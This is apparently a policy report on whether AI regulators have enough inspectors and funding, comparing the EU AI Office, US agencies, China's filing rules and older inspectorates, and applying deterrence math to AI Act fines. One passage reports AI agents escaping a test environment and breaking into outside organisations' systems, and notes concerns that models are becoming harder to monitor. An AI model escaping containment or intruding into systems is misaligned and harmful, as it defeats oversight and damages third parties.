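The AI Office, by contrast, already knows which companies develop the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Office may evaluate these companies' models and pursue fines, including how providers must give it access and how it may appoint outside experts.

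The Office began by sending requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

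A safety unit of about 40 people can easily review thirty sets of answers. If two specialists spend two weeks on each, the work takes 120 weeks of staff time, which is less than three people work in a year. Checking whether the answers are true takes much longer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter sent to EU leaders in November, which argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

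The Office's hardest case began before it had any power to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Stan, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

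The Commission learned of both cases from the companies rather than by inspection. Both companies told it privately before they went public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

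Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking a test. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exemption puts testing outside the law. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would mean little if the Act covered nothing that happened during development. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act in the real world, though OpenAI had not meant them to.

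The claim to the exemption may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale, since a provider testing a product its customers already use has a weaker claim than one testing an unreleased model. At a briefing on 11 September, the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

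By late November, the steps the Commission had disclosed were still mainly questions, meetings and warnings. Three and a half months is a short time for a first investigation, and a fine based on a doubtful reading of the Act would invite a long court case. More engineers would help the Office find out how the agents escaped and whether the new safeguards work, but only the EU's lawmakers and courts can settle what the exemption means.

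### American enforcement after the harm

U.S. regulators can often avoid the question of whether an AI law applies by using a general law instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, uses the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how long enforcement can take. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. In one five-day period, more than 130 stores received over 900 alerts for the same image. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track its errors afterwards. The company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security in December 2023, after it had stopped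 using the system in 2020.

An inspector could have found the fault at once in 2013 by asking for the accuracy tests on Rite Aid's system, because there were none. But no federal rule required a company to register such a system or show it to anyone, so the FTC would have had to pick Rite Aid from among all the country's retailers. In 2025 the agency planned to shrink to about 1,100 staff, who also handle mergers, scams and privacy.

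The FTC's newer cases concern AI developers. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands can reveal a lot about how a company works internally, but they cover two companies and follow incidents that the companies had already disclosed.

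States can also sue. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state has to prove its case in court, which could take years, but it does not need to show that an EU-style duty covers pre-release testing. A lawsuit also lets lawyers obtain internal documents that an inspector might never see. The threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it works best when the harm is large and the culprit is easy to identify. It is unlikely to do much for rejected job applicants who each suffered a small, invisible disadvantage.

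### Automated vehicles: testing the fix

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the vehicles are on the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so it does not have to search for problems itself, as New York tried and failed to do. NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting rules in 2025.

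In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million cars and changed their software. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the fix worked. It soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had received the update.

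More investigators would probably have shortened those 28 months. They could also have tested the new software before millions of drivers relied on it. But the agency lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, and the people dismissed that February included some of its small team of automation specialists. Its caseload grew in the same year. In October alone it opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using the more advanced Full Self-Driving software, which covered some 2.9 million cars, and another into robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that had passed stopped school buses.

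The school bus case depended heavily on evidence from outside the agency. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles that school year. Five happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, so the district had in effect done the retest that a regulator would otherwise have had to do itself. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December.

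### Medical devices: every product, but not in depth

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans, before they go on sale. Companies must apply to the agency, so it doesn't need to search the market for these devices. The FDA authorised six AI-enabled devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023, and its public list passed 1,200 in mid-2025. The agency's device centre has roughly 2,000 staff, but they cover everything from bandages to pacemakers, and AI devices are still a small part of their work.

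Devices in this group cannot be sold without a review, so the coverage rate before sale stays at 100% however many companies apply. A shortage of reviewers instead leads to delays or shallower reviews. The law also limits how much evidence reviewers can ask for. The FDA clears about 97% of AI devices through a route in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial.

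*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no published clinical testing. A recall can be a good sign because it shows that someone noticed the fault, but faults that appear so soon suggest that a clinical study might have caught some of them before the devices reached patients. More reviewers could read the files more closely, but they would still have no trial results to check if the company was not required to run a trial.

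The FDA has also tried to limit the work that updates create. A manufacturer may submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again as long as it follows the plan, though someone still has to check that it does.

### China's filing system

China checks generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total passed 600 in November 2025, so the regulator was adding more than one service every working day on average. By comparison,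 New York's department reviewed 32 companies in two years.

In China, AI companies do most of the testing themselves. A technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks and how providers should measure them. A provider must have at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of 500 harmless questions. Local officials examine a provider's application before the national regulator does, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also test the models with their own questions.

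Fixed thresholds make this fast, because an official can compare a refusal rate with 95% in minutes, whereas an EU inspector has to argue about what level of accuracy is "appropriate". The regulator can also spread the work across provincial offices and keep an unregistered service off the market. But the system is much better at checking what a chatbot will say than what happens when people rely on it. Many of the listed risks concern political content that the state bans. A hiring program used only inside a company does not have to be filed, and a model can pass a 2,000-question test and still break out of a test environment. No independent auditor has published a recheck of the filings like the one done in New York, so outsiders don't know how many violations the officials miss.

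### Which failures would more inspectors have cured?

| Failure | Would more inspectors have cured it? |
|---|---|
| New York missed faults in published audits | Partly; it also failed to use its own procedures and the city's experts |
| New York could not tell which employers the law covered | Hardly; employers needed a duty to declare their tools |
| The AI Office relies on what providers say about themselves | Largely, if the new staff can test models |
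| The EU law may exempt tests before release | No; lawmakers or courts must settle it |
| Rite Aid's faults went unpunished for years | Partly; the FTC also had no list of such systems |
| Tesla's recall took 28 months and crashes continued | Largely |
| AI medical devices went on sale without clinical trials | No; the law did not require them |

More inspectors help most where the regulator already knows whom to inspect and the rule is clear. Elsewhere, lawmakers can make each inspector more productive at little public cost. Suppose New York hired ten inspectors who each spent 800 hours a year on inspections. If it took 80 hours to prove that the law covers an employer and 20 to check its audit, they could handle 80 employers a year. If employers had to declare their tools and how they used them, and this cut the 80 hours to 5, the ten inspectors could handle 320. The city would need 40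 inspectors to handle that many without changing the law.

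## How have other inspectorates coped when the activity they police grew?

Older inspectorates have had decades to adapt to growth, and their coverage now varies widely. At its current pace, the US workplace safety agency would need almost two centuries to visit every workplace it oversees. By contrast, every operating American nuclear plant has at least two government inspectors permanently stationed there.

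### Workplaces, tax returns and personal data

The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, counts workplace inspectors each year in its report *Death on the Job*. The 2026 edition found 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. That is about 7,300 workplaces per inspector. The federal inspectors, who work for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), would need 191 years to visit each of their workplaces once, up from 84 years in 1991. The ratio worsened between 2021 and 2025 because the number of workplaces rose from 10.4 million to 12 million while the number of federal inspectors fell from 755 to 618.

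Few employers face a 191-year wait. OSHA sends its inspectors mainly to dangerous industries and to workplaces where someone has died or complained, so they may visit a large building site every few years but never visit an accountant's office. But the average wait is getting longer. OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in a six-month period of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to internal data in *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

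Audit coverage has also fallen for the richest US taxpayers, although there are few of them and each audit can bring in a lot of money. Around 2010 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited roughly a fifth of individual returns that reported at least $10 million of income. For tax year 2019 it audited 11%. The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives 6.6% for 2021, the latest year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed. At that rate, someone with such an income could expect an audit about once in 15 years. For incomes of $1 million to $5 million the rate was 0.9%, or once in 111 years.

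The IRS makes up for some of this by using computers to compare tax returns with what employers and banks report. It closed 987,460 cases this way in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits. Matching works for wages and interest, which someone else reports, but much less well for business profits.

The IRS also tried to keep up by hiring. After Congress voted it extra money in 2022, the number of examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 to 27,217 in fiscal year 2024, as Taxgirl (2026) reports from the Treasury inspector general's data. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000, and the IRS planned to audit 16.5% of those with incomes above $10 million by tax year 2026. Then the Trump administration cut the workforce, and by 10 January 2026 only 17,517 of these staff were left, fewer than before the hiring. The IRS started 30% fewer audits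 of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and 27% fewer of those with incomes above $400,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

European data protection authorities receive large numbers of complaints, and EU data protection law requires them to respond to every one, including petty and repetitive ones. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024) drew on 70 interviews with the authorities' staff in all 27 member states. Most interviewees said they lacked the time and people to handle them all. Many authorities therefore put complaints ahead of their other work, and some could not open investigations on their own initiative. Companies and complainants also increasingly challenged the authorities in court, which took up more staff time.

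France's data protection authority had just under 300 staff in 2024 and received 17,772 complaints, about 60 per employee. It carried out 321 inspections. France has well over a million businesses with employees, so at that rate the authority would need more than 3,000 years to inspect each of them once. AI authorities have a little more freedom, because the AI Act requires them to take complaints into account but does not oblige them to investigate each one. They would lose that freedom if they promised every complainant a full answer.

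### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. It has about 150 of them, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, and the country has 95 operating reactors. Other inspectors visit from regional offices and headquarters to examine particular subjects in depth.

Keeping inspectors permanently on site does not guarantee that inspections stay equally thorough from year to year. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant but cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, according to its *NRC Adopts Leaner, More Risk-Focused Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cited the industry's good safety record, better technology and a presidential order. The coverage rate stays at 100%, so it does not reflect the cut.

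Large banks have even more inspectors on site. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, and a US Senate investigation found that the OCC first learned of the trouble from the press. The bank had not reported the trades clearly, and the examiners had not followed up on warning signs in the data they received. Smaller banks don't have resident teams, but US law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, well-run ones.

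Bank supervisors have also struggled with growth. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that banking assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

The European Commission's supervision of very large online platforms is the closest recent parallel to AI. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025 it had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff supervising 24 services, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That is nearly six people per service.

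| Who is checked | How often, or by how many people | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, by the French data protection authority | Less than once in 3,000 years | Taxpayers |
| US workplaces, by federal OSHA | Once in 191 years | Taxpayers |
| US taxpayers with $1 million to $5 million of income | Once in 111 years | Taxpayers |
| US taxpayers with $10 million or more | Once in 15 years | Taxpayers |
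| US insured banks | Every 12 to 18 months; resident teams at the largest | Mostly banks |
| Very large platforms in the EU | About six staff per service | Platforms |
| US nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors each | Plant owners |

### Why some sites get close attention

The number of sites explains much of the difference in how closely inspectorates cover them. Two resident inspectors at each of 12 million workplaces would require 24 million people. But a small number doesn't guarantee close coverage. Only some tens of thousands of Americans report income of $10 million or more a year, and the IRS still audits a much smaller share of them than it did in 2010. Bank examiners, meanwhile, cover all of the more than 4,000 insured banks in the United States, though there are far more banks than reactors.

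Inspection is much easier when operators need a licence. Nobody may run a reactor or a bank without one, so the regulator has a complete list of sites and can make access for inspectors a condition of staying in business. OSHA has no such list of dangerous workplaces, because most employers can open without its permission. New York's consumer department also lacked a list when it tried to find employers that used hiring software.

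Governments seem to respond more to the size of a single accident than to the total harm. Work injuries kill about 5,000 Americans a year, usually one or two at a time, and OSHA's coverage has still fallen. The nuclear regulator had assigned only 20 resident inspectors by 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody, but it frightened the country. The regulator then expanded the programme to every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Congress's auditors reported in *Is It Working* that the agency planned to have 174 residents by the end of fiscal year 1981.

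Whether the coverage lasts depends on funding. US law requires several inspections of every mine each year, a requirement as firm as the one for banks. However, taxpayers fund the mine inspectorate, and El Semanario (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO found it has too few inspectors to meet the requirement. Bank and nuclear supervisors, by contrast, can charge the companies they inspect.

AI has both kinds of target. The dozen or so leading developers resemble reactors or large banks, since one failure could harm many people, and the deployers resemble workplaces. The NRC's reactor safety programme has about 1,237 staff who work directly on reviews, inspections and similar tasks, or 13 for each operating reactor, though some work on new designs. The same ratio for a dozen AI developers would require 156 people, close to the 160 that eight think tanks asked the Commission to provide by 2030. Reactors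 and AI companies need different checks, but the comparison shows that the request would be ordinary in a field that governments consider dangerous.

### How the nuclear regulator charges

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover close to 100% of its budget from the industry, apart from activities that Congress has excluded. According to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), Congress approved a budget of $971.5 million, and the NRC subtracted $152.6 million for excluded work, such as help for state regulators and some international activities. After small billing adjustments, it had to collect $818.8 million.

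The NRC collects this money through hourly charges and annual fees. Companies now pay $337 an hour for the NRC's work on their own licences and inspections, which should bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees supply the other $630.6 million. The NRC budgeted $682.4 million for operating reactors and expected hourly charges to cover $158.6 million of that. Small adjustments raised the remaining $523.8 million to $527.6 million. Dividing this among 95 reactors gives an annual fee of $5.554 million each.

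At the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, the 200-hour AI inspection in the earlier example would cost a provider $67,400. More than half of that rate pays for managers, computers, buildings and other overheads, on which the NRC spends $1.18 for every dollar of pay and benefits for staff who do the direct work. Budgets for AI inspectors that count only salaries will therefore fall well short.

These fees don't make the budget grow automatically. If a 96th reactor opened and Congress didn't change the budget, each owner's fee would drop to about $5.5 million and the NRC would have no more money. Congress can also raise the budget too early. It increased the agency's funds by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of new reactors in the 2000s that never came, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Fees don't protect staffing levels from politics either. The NRC expected about 121 fewer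 direct staff in 2026, mainly because people had accepted the government's offer of paid resignation or left on their own, even though the industry was paying nearly all of the agency's costs.

### Drug review: paying for speed

The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, after slow reviews angered both patients and manufacturers. In fiscal year 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, plus an annual fee for each approved product. These fees now cover around two-thirds of the cost of the human drug programme. In return, the FDA promises to complete most reviews by set deadlines. The FDA can collect the fees only if its ordinary funding stays above a minimum level, so Congress may not simply use them to replace public money.

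The FDA adjusts the total each year for inflation and for the expected number of applications and meetings, so its budget can track the workload much more closely than the NRC's does. The FDA used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to congressional auditors.

But the law at first barred the FDA from spending the fees on the safety of drugs already on sale. Lawmakers loosened this rule in 2002 and again in 2007. The mistake is relevant to AI because EU inspectors will examine most high-risk systems only after sale. Approval fees would not fund that work unless the law allowed it.

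### The Digital Services Act: a fee with a cap

Each year the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest platforms the following year. It divides that cost equally among the services, then adjusts each share for the service's number of users, according to the Commission's fee rules. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income (European Commission, 2023), so a company with €20 billion in profit pays at most €10 million. The Commission charged a total of €54.8 million for 2026, an average of about €2.3 million per service.

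The cap depends on profit, so a loss-making platform pays nothing, however many people use it. Other providers make up the difference as far as their own caps allow. This rule would be awkward for AI, because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money for years on chips and data centres.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fees for 2023, and the EU's General Court ruled in their favour in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, when the DSA required a delegated act, a general regulation that Parliament and the member states can block. The judges found no error in the companies' duty to pay. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final so that the Commission could adopt the method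 properly.

Appeals are pending, and by March 2026 eleven fee cases were before the EU courts. Some companies also object to the Commission's use of the whole group's profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The litigation has taken up Commission lawyers' time but has not interrupted funding so far, as every provider paid its 2026 fee on time.

### A levy that grows with the industry

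The fees charged by the NRC and under the DSA recover a budget that officials or legislators have already set. With a levy at a fixed percentage of revenue, the regulator's income instead rises whenever the industry's does. The OCC comes close to this model, since it charges banks according to their assets.

Suppose an AI industry has €10 billion in revenue and pays 0.1% of it to an inspectorate. The levy brings in €10 million, which pays for 50 inspectors at €200,000 each, including overheads. Revenue then grows by 50% a year and the cost of an inspector by 4%. The last column shows what happens if the government instead gives the inspectorate a fixed €10 million a year.

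| Year | Industry revenue | Levy | Inspectors paid from the levy | Inspectors paid from a fixed €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €10 billion | €10 million | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | €34 billion | €34 million | 150 | 44 |
| 5 | €76 billion | €76 million | 312 | 41 |

With a fixed budget, the authority loses nine inspectors even if nobody votes for a cut. The levy also falls behind if the number of systems grows faster than revenue. If the authority starts with 2,000 systems and the number doubles every year, each inspector's load rises from 40 systems to about 205 with the levy and about 1,560 without it. Falling prices make it likely that systems will outgrow revenue, because companies can run many more of them for the same money.

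A revenue levy also raises less in a slump, when companies may be cutting corners, so the inspectorate needs a reserve. It misses systems that nobody sells, such as a credit model that a bank builds for itself. And a regulator whose income depends on an industry's sales may become reluctant to restrict them.

### Do AI laws charge developers?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

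The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. These shares cover all the office's direct and indirect costs, with no cap. The act doesn't define pro rata, so the office may have to decide whether developers pay equal shares or pay by revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and 12 developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

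A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the fee. This gives the office a list of companies and a source of money without requiring it to approve models as a licensing body would. The Act otherwise relies mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and risk assessment summaries. It sets no number of inspections, so the fee could pay for people who read documents rather than inspectors. California's frontier AI law, which New York's closely resembles, has no comparable charge.

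The EU AI Act doesn't have a general supervisory fee either. The EU budget pays for the AI Office, and national budgets pay for most market surveillance authorities. The Commission has not treated fees as a standard part of regulating technology, and said it had no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. A levy on AI providers could also pay for inspections of deployers, and collecting it would be far easier than billing hundreds of thousands of employers.

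### What specialists cost

Even a well-funded authority has to attract staff. Most of the Commission's DSA staff are contract agents, who cost an average of €126,839 each in 2025. That figure includes social contributions, office space and computers, so their salaries are considerably lower. US federal employees on the general pay scale earn at most a little under $200,000. Leading American AI developers have advertised engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and shares can add much more.

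Government pay does not have to be this far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired staff away from the AI Office, has offered up to about £145,000 for technical posts. The OCC can set its own pay scale, which helps it compete with the banks it examines. Paying 50 specialists an extra €150,000 each would cost an authority €7.5 million a year, less than half of the €15.7 million in DSA fees that the Commission left unspent in 2025. Civil service pay rules can therefore be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

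Hiring rules, as well as pay, can make it hard to recruit specialists. Data protection officials told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that in some countries they had to hire through general public service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. The authorities then had to train the new staff on the job, which slowed their work and lowered its quality.

Job security used to be the government's main advantage over industry as an employer, and in the United States it has weakened. More than 3,000 revenue agents, the IRS employees who carry out audits, left between January and May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Examiners and Agents Slammed in Staffing Cuts, Watchdog Says* (2025). The federal government had recruited more than 200 AI specialists in a campaign that began in late 2023, and many of them lost their jobs or left in early 2025. Candidates who remember this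 may ask for higher pay or not apply.

### Can money buy scarce skills quickly?

The DSA accounts partly support sceptics who argue that extra money will go unspent because there are too few AI specialists to hire. In 2024 the Commission spent €6.8 million less on staff than it had forecast because recruitment took longer than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). In 2025 it underspent by another €8.1 million, enough to pay for about 53 more people at that year's average cost. The Commission says it needs the same number for its new supervision of AI systems.

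The same accounts also show that the money did increase staffing, but late. Full-time equivalent staff rose 70%, from about 81 in 2024 to 138 in 2025. At 2024's average cost per person, the amount originally forecast for 2024 would have paid for about 125 people. The Commission passed that level in 2025, roughly a year behind schedule.

It also bought help while it was recruiting. In 2024 it spent €13.9 million on ten outside contracts, for work such as monitoring compliance and gathering evidence, and €7 million on support from its own research centre for algorithms. An AI authority could likewise hire a testing company for a few months, though its own staff would still have to judge the results. The company must not also work for the developer under inspection.

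The nuclear regulator expanded quickly partly because it could recruit people with closely related training, including former members of the US Navy's nuclear programme. AI authorities could recruit statisticians, security testers and software auditors, who may cost less than people who build frontier models. An inspector checking whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently, for example, does not need to know how to train a large language model.

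Training and turnover still cause delays. Suppose an authority has 50 trained specialists, loses 20% of them a year and wants to grow by 40%. It must hire 30 people, 10 to replace those who leave and 20 to grow. If they arrive evenly through the year and each needs six months of training, the authority will end the year with 70 employees but will have done the inspection work of only about 49 trained people. With the same growth rate in the second year, it will do the work of about 64.

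An authority therefore has to start hiring well before it needs the inspectors. The EU's high-risk rules for hiring tools start to apply in December 2027. If recruitment runs a year late, as it did for the DSA, and training takes another six months, an authority needed the money for inspectors by June 2026 to have them ready in time. Most member states had not designated all their authorities by then.

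## Can a small chance of inspection still deter?

Most authorities will be short of inspectors for years, so much depends on how companies behave when nobody is checking them. An employer that expects an inspector once in a century may still follow the rules if the consequences of getting caught are severe enough. Economists have a formula for how severe they need to be. Researchers have measured how inspections and publicity affect injuries, tax payments and pollution, and their results only partly fit the formula.

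### Becker's calculation

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) modelled law-breaking as an economic choice: people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than they expect to lose from being punished. The state can deter them by spending more on police and courts, which makes punishment more likely, or by making punishment more severe.

A company deciding whether to obey a regulation will comply, on this model, when:

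audit probability × detection probability × penalty > saving from violating

A company's chance of being fined for a violation is the chance that an inspector comes (the audit probability) multiplied by the chance that the inspector then finds the violation (the detection probability), assuming that the authority fines every violation it finds. Compliance pays when this chance is higher than the saving from the violation divided by the fine. A company that saves €10,000 by skipping a test and risks a fine of €1 million will comply if its chance of being fined is above 1%.

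The model therefore seems to offer understaffed authorities a way out, since legislators can raise a maximum fine at almost no cost.

### What the AI Act's maximum fines imply

Article 99 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (*Chapter XII*) caps most fines, including those for breaching high-risk duties, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and usually no more than €50 million in turnover, the cap is the lower of the two.

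A small company with €50 million in turnover might save €100,000 by not testing its hiring tool for bias. The most it can be fined is 3% of its turnover, or €1.5 million, so complying is cheaper only if the chance of being caught and fined is at least 6.7%. A company with €10 billion in turnover that saves €1 million risks a fine of €300 million, so a 0.33% chance is enough to make complying cheaper. The table adds a mid-sized company and shows how the required chance changes if the authority imposes only a tenth of the maximum fine.

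| Company | Turnover | Saving | Maximum fine | Chance needed at the maximum | Chance needed at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €50 million | €100,000 | €1.5 million | 6.7% | 67% |
| Mid-sized | €150 million | €200,000 | €4.5 million | 4.4% | 44% |
| Large | €10 billion | €1 million | €300 million | 0.33% | 3.3% |

In the earlier worked example, an authority inspected 10.6% of systems a year and found 60% of the violations in them. If it chose systems at random, a violator would have a 6.4% chance of being caught each year. The large company would clearly do better by complying, but the small one would gain slightly by violating. If the number of systems then doubled every year while staff grew by 10% a year, the chance would fall to about 0.32% after five years, just too low to deter even the large company.

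Low coverage may therefore deter very large companies but not small ones, though company size matters only through its effect on the saving as a share of turnover. All three companies in the table face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, so the chance of a maximum fine needed to deter them depends only on that share, which is 0.2% for the small company and 0.01% for the large one. Such a gap is realistic for the cost of testing or documenting one system, which doesn't grow much with company size, but much less so when the violation concerns a company's main product. Providers of general-purpose models face the same percentage limit, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. If a developer with €10 billion in turnover could earn an extra €200 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety work, it would take a 67% chance of the maximum fine to deter it.

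The July amendment reduced the fines that many mid-sized companies could face. The amended text on EUR-Lex extends the "whichever is lower" rule to small mid-caps for breaches of high-risk duties and for false information, but not for breaches of the Act's bans. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines small mid-caps as companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The mid-sized company in the table used to risk a fine of €15 million and now risks €4.5 million, so the chance needed to deter it rose from 1.3% to 4.4%.

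EUbusiness counts 43,420 large companies in the EU, of which around 38,000 fall into the new mid-cap category. The remaining 5,400 or so, plus large foreign companies, still face the higher limit for high-risk breaches.

Lawmakers set the lower limits because a €15 million fine would close many small firms. But read literally, the rule sets a maximum fine of zero for a start-up with no turnover last year. An authority could still order the start-up to withdraw its product. For a company with only one product, that may be a heavier penalty than any fine the Act allows.

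### Where the formula goes wrong

Authorities will seldom impose the maximum fine. Article 99 requires them to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, how much the company cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. A first offender that made an honest mistake and cooperated might pay a hundredth of the maximum. At that level, it would take a 33% chance of being caught to deter even the large company in the table. The small company would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught, because it would save €100,000 and pay €15,000.

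Managers may also treat a very small risk as no risk. A 0.33% chance each year means about one fine every 300 years, so a manager who stays for five years has less than a 2% chance of seeing one. But the saving appears in this year's budget. Managers can also make the opposite error, because people often overestimate a rare danger they have just read about.

Raising fines also stops adding deterrence once they exceed what a company can pay. A €1 million fine deters a start-up with €200,000 left no more than a €200,000 fine does, and its founders can close the company and open another. This limit is low for the small AI companies that the authority is least likely to inspect.

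A company that doesn't know it is breaking the law doesn't weigh the risk of being caught and fined. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV screener, and so becomes a provider without noticing, won't respond to a higher fine, but it might respond to a letter explaining the rule.

The formula can also understate deterrence because it counts only the fine. A provider that inspectors catch may also lose customers, face lawsuits from people its system harmed and have to rebuild a product it has already sold. A large company that could easily pay the fine may still care a lot about these other consequences.

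### Harrington's puzzle

Companies in the United States complied with pollution rules more often than the formula would predict. *Regulatory dealing*, a paper by the economists Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw and that the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies complied a significant part of the time.

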